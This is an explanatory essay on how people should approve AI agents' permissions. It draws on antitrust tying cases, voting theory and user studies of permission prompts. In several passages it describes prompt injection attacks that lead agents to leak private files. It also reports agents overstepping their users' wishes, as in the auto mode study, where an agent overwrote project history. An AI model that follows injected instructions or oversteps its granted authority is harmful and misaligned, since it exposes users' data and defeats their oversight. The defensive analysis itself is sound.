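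The court rejected that argument. Whether a seller is offering one product or two depends on demand, even when the two are functionally linked. Earlier cases had treated tabulating machines and their punch cards as separate products, although the cards were useless without a machine. Patients and surgeons often asked for particular anaesthetists, so there was separate demand for anaesthesia.

The hospital still won. The court explained that tying is unlawful when a seller uses its control over one product to force buyers to take another they do not want or would rather get elsewhere. About 70 percent of patients in the parish went to other hospitals, so this one had little power to force a purchase on patients.

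A developer can apply the same test by offering both versions. Suppose 200 shop owners can choose restocking with a capped or an uncapped card, at the same price and neither preselected. If 170 take the capped card, most customers want the benefit without the extra authority, and the developer should offer it that way. The other 30 may run shops with large seasonal orders, and they can still choose the uncapped card.

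If the developer will not run this test, its competitors' products provide indirect evidence. A company that could lose customers has little reason to bundle two things unless bundling them saves more than buyers value choosing them separately. There might be a good technical reason for unlimited spending if every competing agent needed it, but Stripe and Walmart already offer spending limits to customers who use agents.

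The legal test was designed to protect competition, so the comparison is limited. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that forcing someone to buy a thing they would not have bought from any seller takes no business from rivals. Most riders fit that description, since the shop owner doesn't want an uncapped credential from anyone. She can use the court's question about demand but shouldn't assume a tied request is illegal.

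### Signs of a tied request

An approver who can't test every item should start with those that show one of these signs:

- The requester gives a vague reason, such as "to improve your experience", and does not say which step would fail without the power.
- The scope goes beyond the task. An agent that restocks overnight, for example, asks to make payments during the day.
- The power is permanent but the need is temporary. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between checking that an agent has the right authority at each step and checking that it does not keep authority for too long.
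- The requester offers no narrower version, even though one is available elsewhere.

Excess scope is common enough to be worth looking for. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 real skills (add-ons for agents) and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly 10 percent, had more privileges than their tasks required. Its restrictions were close to a large-scale removal test. They cut excess actions by about 89 percent, and the legitimate tasks still worked.

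The shop's request clearly shows three of the signs. It gives no reasons, sets no spending limit, and covers daytime payments and purchases other than stock. The missing end date is less suspicious because the shop closes every night, although the owner could ask for a credential that works only while the shop is closed.

### False alarms

An item can fail these checks and still be necessary. In Noyan's evaluation, the model denied at least one required permission in 21 percent of the test tasks at its recommended setting, and the full system did so in 23 percent. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, denied a required permission in only 11 percent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system fit for use should deny required permissions in fewer than 10 percent of tasks while keeping average precision at 0.90 or higher,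 but no setting met both conditions.

Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too coarse. A single permission to read a database, for example, covers both harmless and sensitive records, so no prediction about it can be right for both. Service catalogues cause a similar problem, because a requester who asks for too much may have chosen the narrowest permission the service offers. The approver should check this before suspecting a rider.

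Rules can also raise false alarms when they check what an agent could do instead of what it does. When Noyan's system fell back on department limits, its rules on forbidden combinations blocked 57 legitimate tasks out of 600. Only one of those tasks would have used both halves of the combination that blocked it.

The removal test can miss rare needs. If the shop needs a particular power on only one night a year, a replay of 100 consecutive nights will miss that night nearly three times out of four. The developer should be allowed to point to such a night and have the testers replay it. Even if the need is real, the agent could ask for permission that night instead of holding the power all year.

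A false alarm usually does less harm than an unnecessary grant if the agent can come back and ask. It does more harm when nobody is available to answer, as in a shop closed for the night. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these systems by false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. Until it does, a claim that a system removes 84 percent of the risk means little without a count of the tasks it breaks.

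### Dependence that the requester builds in

A requester can also defeat the removal test by changing the product. The purchasing agent's developer could make the ordering software start only if the payment credential has no limit. The capped card would then succeed on 0 of 100 nights, and the software really would depend on the unlimited credential, even though the developer had no good reason to design it that way.

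A similar issue arose in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which a federal appeals court decided in 2001. Microsoft required computer makers that licensed Windows to also take its browser, Internet Explorer. Users of Windows 95 could remove the browser through a standard menu, but Microsoft took that option out of Windows 98. It also put browser code in the same files as code that Windows needed, so deleting those files would cripple the operating system.

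Microsoft argued that combining the products helped other software developers, who could rely on browser functions being present on every computer instead of supplying their own. The court took this argument seriously. It also pointed out that a test based on past demand could penalise the first company to combine two products well. When carmakers first built starter motors into cars, for example, people were still buying the motors separately. The court therefore rejected an automatic ban on this kind of software tying and sent that claim back to the lower court to weigh the benefits against the harm.

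But Microsoft could not justify every design choice with a general argument for integration. It named no specific benefit of removing the menu option or mixing the code, and the court held that both had unlawfully protected its monopoly. Microsoft did give technical reasons for a third choice, which made Windows sometimes open Internet Explorer even if the user had selected another browser. For instance, Windows' help system relied on features that the main rival browser lacked. The government did not rebut those reasons, and the court did not hold Microsoft liable for that choice. The court also noted that a reason for including one component may not justify including the whole package.

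An approver can use the same approach when a removal test fails. The requester should explain what the integration achieves and why a narrower design could not achieve it. Even if the purchasing agent has a good reason to hold a card, leaving the card without a limit needs its own reason. The approver can also check whether an earlier version of the product, or a competitor's, works without the item. If last month's version accepted capped cards and this month's does not, the developer should be able to name the change that made the limit unworkable.

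Some developers will have a good explanation of why the benefit needs the authority. An agent that can add suppliers might compare prices across the whole market and save the shop more than the six extra nights are worth. The owner would then have to decide how to handle the dependence, which is a separate problem from checking whether it exists.

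## When the items cannot be separated

If market-wide price comparison really depends on letting the purchasing agent add suppliers, the shop owner can't take the savings and refuse the power. How she should respond depends on why the items can't be separated. The benefit may technically require the power. Several powers may be dangerous together even if each is tolerable alone. Approvers' views of one item may depend on another. Or the request may be a compromise, or an upgrade to the underlying model, that can't be divided.

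### Powers that the benefit requires

An agent can't send email without some right to send it. Asking about that right separately would be pointless, because an approver who refused it would also be refusing the benefit. The right and the benefit belong in one question, which should cover only as much power as the benefit needs.

Email services often grant the right to send as a single permission that covers any message to any address. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide to agent security, describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises a user's inbox and replies to messages. Its developers could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before the bot sends it. Both versions still send email, so the bot needs the right to send only some messages to be useful. It gets the right to write to anyone at any time because the service does not offer a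 narrower permission.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there. If a mail service offers only the broad permission, a company can place its own software between the agent and the service, as ConLeash does for tool calls, to hold back messages to unlisted addresses. This works only if the agent can't get the credential and bypass the software.

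An approver can test whether a benefit really requires a power, or whether the power is just defined too broadly, by narrowing it one detail at a time and repeating the removal test. For example, the shop's developer could restrict the agent to 40 wholesalers the owner has reviewed. If the agent still finds most of the savings, it never needed an open-ended right to add suppliers. If the savings disappear, they do depend on that right, and the owner has to weigh the two together.

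### Powers that are dangerous together

The best-known dangerous combination in AI security is an agent that can read private data, handle untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users against creating this combination by mixing tools. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, and the agent follows it, collecting the user's private files and sending them to the attacker. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three powers.

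*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case reported by Snyk Labs, a security research group. An agent had one tool that fetched web pages and another that converted files, including files on the user's computer, into a simple text format. When a user wanted only a summary of a web page, the agent could end up reading a local file and sending it to the page's author. Each step was a valid use of a tool, so a reviewer who checked the steps one by one would have found nothing wrong.

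Voting on the powers one by one can produce this combination. Suppose the three partners of an accounting firm decide by majority which powers to give an email assistant. Ruth wants it to summarise clients' messages, including those from strangers, but never to write to anyone. Omar wants it to write to clients using their files, and to read messages only from known senders. Jill wants it to answer enquiries from the public without seeing any client files. All three understand the attack and would rather have no assistant than one with all three powers.

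| Partner | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jill | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2-1 | Passes 2-1 | Passes 2-1 |

The firm gets an assistant with all three powers, the outcome every partner ranks last. Nobody manipulated the vote. A single vote on the whole bundle would have failed 0-3, so in this case splitting the request caused the harm.

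Meta's Rule of Two would have prevented it. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

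The partners could adopt the rule before they vote, so that a result containing all three powers never takes effect. They would then need a way to choose which power to drop. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an automatic method for a fictional company. If an agent's permissions would combine reading a database with sending external email or web requests, the system removes the external communication. At the accounting firm, this method would always give Ruth what she wants, and Omar and Jill might reasonably object.

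The firm may not have to choose. The Rule of Two applies to each session, so the partners could run three assistants, each with a different pair of powers. Meta also describes an agent that browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate for the rest of that session before it opens internal systems. But separate sessions protect the firm only if an attacker's text cannot pass from one to another. In a demonstration for *Scan Before You Install* (2026), an instruction hidden in a GitHub issue, a kind of online bug report, came back to an agent through its stored conversation history. The agent had permission to read that history and to send messages on Slack, but neither permission meant the user had agreed to send the stored information to a recipient the attacker chose. Three assistants with a shared memory would have much the same weakness as one assistant with all three powers.

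The rule is also a poor guide to which pairs are acceptable. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent with untrusted inputs and the ability to change things can do harm even if it has no access to private data. For example, Jill's assistant could promise a stranger a refund. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that human supervision fails if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

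*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often add-ons for agents, called skills, form risky pairs. The researchers inspected 1,520 skills from a public registry and found 651 that broke none of their ten rules individually. An automatic scan of all 211,575 pairs of these skills flagged 22.25 percent. The scan was deliberately broad, so a human reviewer, with help from two language models, checked a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a rule. After weighting for how common each kind of match was, the researchers estimated that 18.2 percent of the matches were real risks, or about 4 percent of all pairs under a further assumption about how matches overlap. They also assumed that the agent can use every installed skill in one session, but some products isolate skills from each other.

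Most pairs were therefore harmless, but a reviewer who reads one skill at a time can't find the harmful ones. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may be able to reach it by combining their capabilities. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which becomes available when an agent holds the other two. Someone should therefore review the approved items as a set before they take effect.

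### Preferences that depend on one another

The partners' vote went wrong because their preferences were not separable. Each partner's view of a power depended on what happened to the other two powers. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker call separable preferences "independent" and give two examples of voters without them. One voter wants longer prison sentences and new prisons but believes the jails are already full, so she would rather have neither measure than longer sentences alone. Another likes two bond issues about equally but fears that passing both would damage the state's credit rating, so he wants exactly one to pass.

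AI requests can create both patterns. The shop owner might let the agent act without notices only if its card has a spending limit. Departments that want agents funded from the same budget are like the voter with the bond issues. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) models voters who care about total cost and finds that their preferences are nonseparable in all but the most extreme cases.

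Brams and colleagues also counted how many preference orders are separable. With two yes-or-no items, four outcomes are possible, and eight of the 24 ways to rank them are separable. With three items, 384 of the 40,320 possible rankings are separable, or less than 1 percent. These counts give every ranking equal weight. Real approvers don't form their opinions at random, so separable preferences are probably much more common than the counts suggest.

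A single approver with linked preferences has little trouble if she can see all the questions before she answers. She controls every result and can choose the combination she likes best. Several approvers voting at the same time have a harder task, because each must answer one question without knowing the outcomes of the other questions.

In a related paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examined the 1990 ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County. Voters passed two of three environmental bond issues and rejected the other. Fewer than 6 percent had chosen that combination, while 26 percent had voted for all three bonds and 25 percent for none. The winning combination was fifth of the eight possible combinations in direct support. But ballots don't show second choices, so many who voted differently may have found the result acceptable.

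Lacy and Niou (2000) showed in *A Problem with Referendums* that when some voters have nonseparable preferences, voting item by item can miss the Condorcet winner, the combination that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. It can even select the Condorcet loser, the combination that would lose to every other. It can also select a combination that every voter ranks last, as the three partners did. Lacy and Niou report one real example of these failures, from a vote held on the internet.

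Voters who think strategically can fail in the opposite way and reject a package that nearly all of them want. *Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2010) gives an example with two measures. Almost every voter wants both to pass, but slightly prefers passing neither to passing only one. A few want neither, and a few want only the first.

Both measures can fail even when one would expect them to pass easily. A voter who wants both may reason that her vote on the first measure matters only if the other votes are tied. If everyone votes for what they want, only the people who want neither measure oppose the first, so in a tie they must make up half of the other voters. Some of the remaining half want only the first measure, so the second has only minority support and will fail. A yes vote could then only give her the first measure alone, which she likes less than having neither. She votes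 no, everyone like her does the same, and in a large election both measures fail. A company could lose two useful permissions this way if each is a liability without the other.

Ahn and Oliveros call this an exposure problem, because a voter who supports one part of a package risks getting that part alone. They also give conditions under which the Condorcet winner passes in a large election with two items. For example, it passes if all voters see the items as complements and the majority's view of each item doesn't depend on the other.

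Experiments suggest that most people don't reason so carefully. In *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, Grandi, Lang and colleagues gave participants payoffs for each combination of two yes-or-no decisions and had them vote in small groups. Some participants had to choose between a safer answer and one that could bring their best or worst result. Depending on the payoffs, 63 to 82 percent took the risk. If voters behave this way, the package in Ahn and Oliveros's example would pass, but the three partners would still get the assistant none of them wants. Board members with a lot at stake may think harder than people in a laboratory, so either failure is possible.

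### Ways of voting on linked items

The most direct solution is to vote on whole combinations. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many combinations as they like, or rank them, with points for each rank deciding the winner. Suppose each partner prefers their own version of the assistant, Ruth and Jill rank Omar's second, and Omar ranks Ruth's second. If each partner approves their top two, Omar's version gets three votes, Ruth's two and Jill's one, so the firm has a version that all three accept. If each partner could vote only for a favourite, the three versions would tie with one vote each.

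A set of n yes-or-no items has 2^n combinations, so three items give eight and ten give 1,024. Brams and colleagues think that ranking more than about eight combinations would burden voters. A reviewer could prepare a shortlist, but whoever chooses it gains some of the agenda setter's power to decide what passes.

Approvers can instead vote on the items in sequence and learn each result before the next vote. Lacy and Niou found that sequential voting never selects a Condorcet loser or a combination that everyone ranks last. This would protect the partners, because once two powers had passed, all three partners would refuse the last one. Lacy and Niou also found that vote trading gives the same protection, and that both methods are easier in legislatures than in referendums. By that reasoning, a board that meets in person can handle linked items better than customers who answer an online poll.

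The order of the votes can still decide whose version wins. Suppose each partner always votes for the version they like best among those still possible. The firm gets Omar's version if it votes on private data first, then untrusted content, then outside communication, but it gets Ruth's if it votes on untrusted content first and private data second. A requester should therefore not choose the order.

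Longer sequences offer weaker protection. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, construct a three-item case in which sequential voting selects a combination that would lose to every alternative except one. They point out that voters know the outcomes of all the other items only when they vote on the last one.

Sequential voting works much better if there is an order in which nobody's view of an item depends on a later one. A group of shop owners might all want a spending limit with or without notices, but be willing to give up notices only if the limit passes. They should vote on the limit first. The three partners have no such order, because the right answer on each power depends on the other two.

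A conditional vote lets approvers state these dependencies themselves. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024) defines a ballot on which each voter states which items affect her view of another and what she would approve in each case. Omar could approve untrusted content only if outside communication is rejected. If each of ten items depends on at most two others, a voter needs to cover at most 40 cases instead of all 1,024 combinations. But approvers may find it hard to check how the count produced the result.

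A group can also repeat a simple vote. In part of Grandi and colleagues' experiment, groups of three, five or seven people saw the tallies after each round and could change their votes. Average payoffs rose in four of the five situations tested and stayed the same in the fifth. Four of the situations had a Condorcet winner. By the last round, groups chose it more often in one of these, equally often in another and less often in the other two. Repetition seems to help people escape bad results more than it helps them find the best one. The researchers chose difficult situations, so repetition may help less with ordinary decisions.

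For two or three linked powers, a vote on combinations is the simplest choice. With a longer list, reviewers can first separate the items that nobody links, then vote on combinations of the rest.

### Compromises that hold only as a package

A compromise can fail if approvers vote on its terms separately. Suppose a company's five directors are deciding whether to let an AI system pay invoices without a person's approval, and whether to hire an auditor to review its payments afterwards.

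| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from operations | Payments only | Both | Neither | Auditor only |
| Two from risk | Both | Neither | Auditor only | Payments only |
| The treasurer | Neither | Auditor only | Both | Payments only |

If the directors vote on the items separately and each votes for their first choice, the payments pass 4-1 and the auditor fails 2-3, so the system gets the power without the safeguard. Three of the five directors rank that result last, and it would lose 2-3 to any alternative, which makes it the Condorcet loser. If the directors voted on the payments and the auditor as a package, it would pass 4-1.

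The directors can avoid the problem by making the safeguard part of the permission, so that the system may pay invoices only while an auditor is reviewing its payments. The power then ends if the auditor leaves and nobody takes over. In general, a limit belongs in the same question as the power it limits. A requester could abuse this by describing a new power as a safeguard, so a reviewer should check that the added item restricts the system or exposes its actions to review.

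Vote trades, like the earlier one between sales and legal, are harder to judge because both parts add authority. Lacy and Niou's results give some support to allowing such trades, because trading prevents the worst outcomes, but a trade can still leave the group worse off. Approvers should therefore be able to choose among the full trade, each of its parts and no change.

### Upgrades whose abilities arrive together

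An agent's developer may offer a new underlying model that repairs software better because it is better at finding flaws. An attacker could use the same skill to break into systems. The customer can't install the useful ability without the dangerous one, because both come from the same model.

Approvers can still separate what the model is able to do from what it may do. ExxonMobil's procedure already does this by assessing a system's capability before setting its autonomy. A company could first give the new model a copy of its code with no network access, then restore the old permissions one at a time as the model passes tests.

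Changing the model can change what an agent does with the same request. Wang and colleagues asked several models to download and run a program, in a test that imitated an attack. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 began the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the request. In a separate control, the researchers varied the installed skills but not the request. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials, so the particular pair of skills mattered less than the model's tendency to comply.

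These trials covered one kind of attack built around one popular skill, so we can't use them to predict how an upgrade will behave elsewhere. But they give approvers reason not to assume that permissions that were safe with the old model will be safe with the new one. The company should treat an upgrade as a new request that covers the model and its permissions together. The alternatives would be to keep the old model or install the new one with fewer permissions.

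### A procedure for a justified joint vote

If two items must share a vote, the requester should have to show why. The owner could handle the request for market-wide price comparison in five steps:

1. **Prove the dependence.** The developer shows that the savings disappear when the agent can't add suppliers, and also when it can choose only from the 40 wholesalers.
2. **Offer real alternatives.** The owner chooses between full price comparison, the version limited to checked wholesalers, and the service she has now. The limited version stays on the list even if it saves less, because she may prefer it.
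3. **Name the authority.** The question states that the agent may buy from businesses she has never dealt with. A label such as "smart sourcing" would hide this.
4. **Set a time limit.** The power ends after, say, 60 days.
5. **Decide again.** The agent keeps the power after that date only if the owner grants it again, with the results of the first 60 days in front of her.

The first step has the best evidence from AI systems. The MiniScope and SkillScope results show that testing can expose false claims of dependence, but not how often a claim passes a careful test.

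Romer and Rosenthal's model supports offering alternatives, and ConLeash's small user study adds a little direct evidence. But if several approvers choose among three options and only first choices are counted, the broadest version could win with 40 percent of the votes while the other 60 percent split between the narrower version and no change. Approval voting or head-to-head votes would reduce this risk.

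Support for naming the authority comes mainly from legal practice. The SEC's rules on voting forms show that large institutions can manage such disclosure, but not that it helps shareholders make better decisions.

The case for a time limit rests on reasoning rather than test results. An expired permission can't cause further harm, and approvers will know more when they decide again. Evidence from Oregon's school levies suggests that a better fallback weakens the requester's threat at each renewal. When the permission expires after 60 days, the service should therefore return to the version with checked wholesalers, so that the owner can refuse the wider power without losing all the savings.

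## Putting the items to the people who decide

Under itemized approval, the shop owner answers six questions instead of clicking once, and a large company's request could easily produce sixty. People who face a long run of questions often stop reading them, so dividing a request could leave approvers with less control than a single yes-or-no vote would give them.

Suppose another owner also values restocking at $300 a month but puts the cost of the extra powers at $320, so she would refuse the bundle. If the developer splits it into sixty questions and she clicks yes to all of them out of habit, she ends up approving the whole bundle anyway.

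### How often people refuse a dangerous command

The largest direct test of this problem concerns permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

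Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused.

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. These figures don't show that bundling makes people more careful, because plans and prompts differ in more than size. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject a plan because she would do the work differently, even if she sees no danger in it. To learn how large a question should be, researchers would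 have to ask some people to approve or reject a set of powers as a bundle and ask others to decide on the same powers one by one.

The figures do show that people who approve almost every command will still say no to a different kind of question. However, approving a plan may not determine what the agent does next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to its later actions.

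The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so something other than fatigue may explain part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent. Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, as an argument for the change.

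An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports worse performance, with the classifier missing 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a set of proposed code changes as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the request did not mention. The post advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

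This weakness matters for authority grants because a classifier can detect that an uncapped credential is risky, but not whether the owner accepts the risk. It could still be useful for screening a request and flagging the dangerous items before the owner sees them, as long as she decides whether to approve each one.

### Rules that postpone the decision

If repeated prompts wear people down, one remedy is to have them decide in advance. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

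One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a model passed on to them, including all seven overreach actions. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| How people decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
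| Every action separately | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| After a model's review | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| By their own rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent interval, 8 to 32 points). The difference between the rules and the model's review was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

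The rules protected people so poorly because most rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to decide later in the day, when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow".

Fatigue from the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation, because these participants saw fewer prompts than people who were asked about every action, yet approved 67 percent of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the other group. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan could not test this, because the comparison includes only actions people had chosen to be asked about.

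"Never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, along with 11 that the tasks required. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". In 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take an action, then left it to an "ask" rule. When prompted, participants approved 24 of those actions. People in all three groups reported feeling equally in control, so an approver's sense of control is poor evidence that a form works.

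The simulation used no real money or data. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap in the original sample alone was larger, at 25 points. The categories were so broad that a single answer about spending had to cover both an airport ride the user had requested and travel insurance she had not. The items on the shop's list are narrower and should be easier to decide. In ConLeash's small user study, people chose lasting permissions more often when each had a boundary.

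The experiment therefore gives little reason to avoid deciding in advance, but good reason to be wary of "ask" as an answer. Yan suggests showing people examples of the prompts that "ask" would produce before they choose it. At the shop, "ask me each time" would mean that the agent stops at 3 a.m. and waits for the owner to wake up, and the form should describe the option that way if it offers it.

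### What approvers need to see

People may also grant too much because they think the system needs it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with its tools. Sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little, and 97 percent of participants approved data the task didn't require at least once, even though they had answered questions about privacy at the start and saw a warning on every permission question.

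Participants also said which data they believed each task needed. They shared unnecessary data 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, compared with about 38 percent when they correctly judged it unnecessary. Participants formed these beliefs themselves, so the difference doesn't prove that correcting the beliefs would change the answers. It is still the best available reason to print the result of the removal test beside each item on the shop's form.

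The sensitivity of the information also affected the answers. Participants withheld their Social Security numbers in about 46 percent of cases where the task needed them, and shared the name of their online workspace in 89 percent of cases where the task did not need it. An item that sounds harmless will get less attention, which is a problem if its label hides what it does.

Software practitioners say they adjust their attention in a similar way. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, surveyed 107 people about permission requests. Nearly 48 percent said they read requests carefully, about a third skim them, and 21 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Evidence from Anthropic's testers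 suggests that people may overstate their care in such self-reports, but the answers still support making the large powers easy to recognise.

Many prompts don't show users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. Users had turned the prompts off in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show the code inside.

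Better information can improve decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

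The volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action, 43.3 percent when they saw its exact details, and 32.5 percent when they saw the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2 percent when they saw the fourth version, which quoted the restriction and stated the consequence beside it, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoices.

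Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two versions contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance. But the median decision took 33 seconds when the screen stated the consequence, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 to 85.8 percent. At 33 seconds each, an owner could reasonably answer six questions, but sixty would take more than half an hour.

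### Tired voters say no

Voters also tire, but they tend to fall back on a different answer. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared voters who met the same contest at different points on their ballots because the number of local issues listed before it varied. After more decisions, people were more likely to skip a contest or take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, 6 percent of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing, and abstentions would have fallen by 8 percent.

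A tired voter thus leans towards refusing a change, while a tired software user leans towards approving it, probably because each takes the easier option. A voter can skip a proposition and move on to the next, but a developer who refuses a command may hold up her own work. Fatigue would then do less harm on a form that counts an unanswered question as a refusal and lets the owner go on to answer the others. She might fail to grant a useful power, but she could grant it later.

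The order of questions may matter less than their number. Texas has ordered its ballot propositions by lottery since 1986, and a proposition's position has almost no connection with its share of the vote. Putting the largest powers first is still a sensible precaution, because it takes little effort and Anthropic's testers seldom refused the dangerous command late in a session.

### Keeping the requester's arguments out of the questions

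The requester may be an AI system, or a developer that uses one to write its appeals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. On political issues, AI shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, did. In another experiment, professional canvassers raised the average charity donation from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

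AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at detecting false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

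These effects were measured in political conversations, so their sizes may not carry over to a settings form. But they suggest fairly directly that the requester should not write the questions, and that any case it makes for approval should be short and separate from them. Someone should also check the requester's claims before the approver reads them, because AI was as persuasive as well-prepared experts even when its messages were limited to human length.

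Anthropic takes a similar precaution with auto mode's classifier, an automated reviewer. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic included those explanations and the outputs of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions.

A board could also wait between hearing a developer's case and voting on it. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on people's views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how quickly it faded, so a week's delay might achieve little.

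### The purchasing agent's form

The form begins by describing the benefit without mentioning any of the powers: by opening time, the agent will have ordered everything on the reorder list at no more than the usual price. Below this, the developer has about 50 words to make its case, in a box labeled with its name. The six questions follow on the same page, so the owner can read them all before answering any.

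In the replayed nights, the full request succeeded on 96 nights out of 100. The middle column gives the result without each power.

| Question | Successful nights without it | If the owner leaves it blank |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent order and pay for stock from your existing suppliers while the shop is closed, up to $____ a night? | 0 of 100 | It drafts orders for you to check, as now |
| May it spend without any limit? | 95 of 100 | Its card stops at your limit |
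| May it pay during opening hours, buy things other than stock, or give the card to another agent? (Opens into three questions) | Not tested; the developer gave no reason | It may do none of these |
| May it buy from businesses you have never dealt with and give them your address? | 90 of 100 | It uses existing suppliers only |
| May it accept a supplier's terms, such as a repeat delivery? | Not tested; the developer gave no reason | It leaves such offers for you |
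| May it act without telling you? | Not tested; the developer gave no reason | It reports every order |

The first question covers the one power that restocking requires, so if the owner refuses it, the other five are pointless. It includes the spending limit, so she settles that before she decides about notices. The remaining questions are ordered roughly from the largest power to the smallest.

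Every blank counts as a refusal, and the owner keeps the restocking service even if she answers no to one of the last five questions. The form has no "accept all" button, since that would restore the original bundle. A "refuse the rest" button would be harmless, because she can return to the form later.

Each question names the consequence in words the owner would use. A small shop has no reviewer to write such questions, but the card company or the online store that distributes the agent could generate them from the agent's actual settings. Hossain and colleagues' software similarly built its statements from a record of what the agent had done and ignored the agent's own account.

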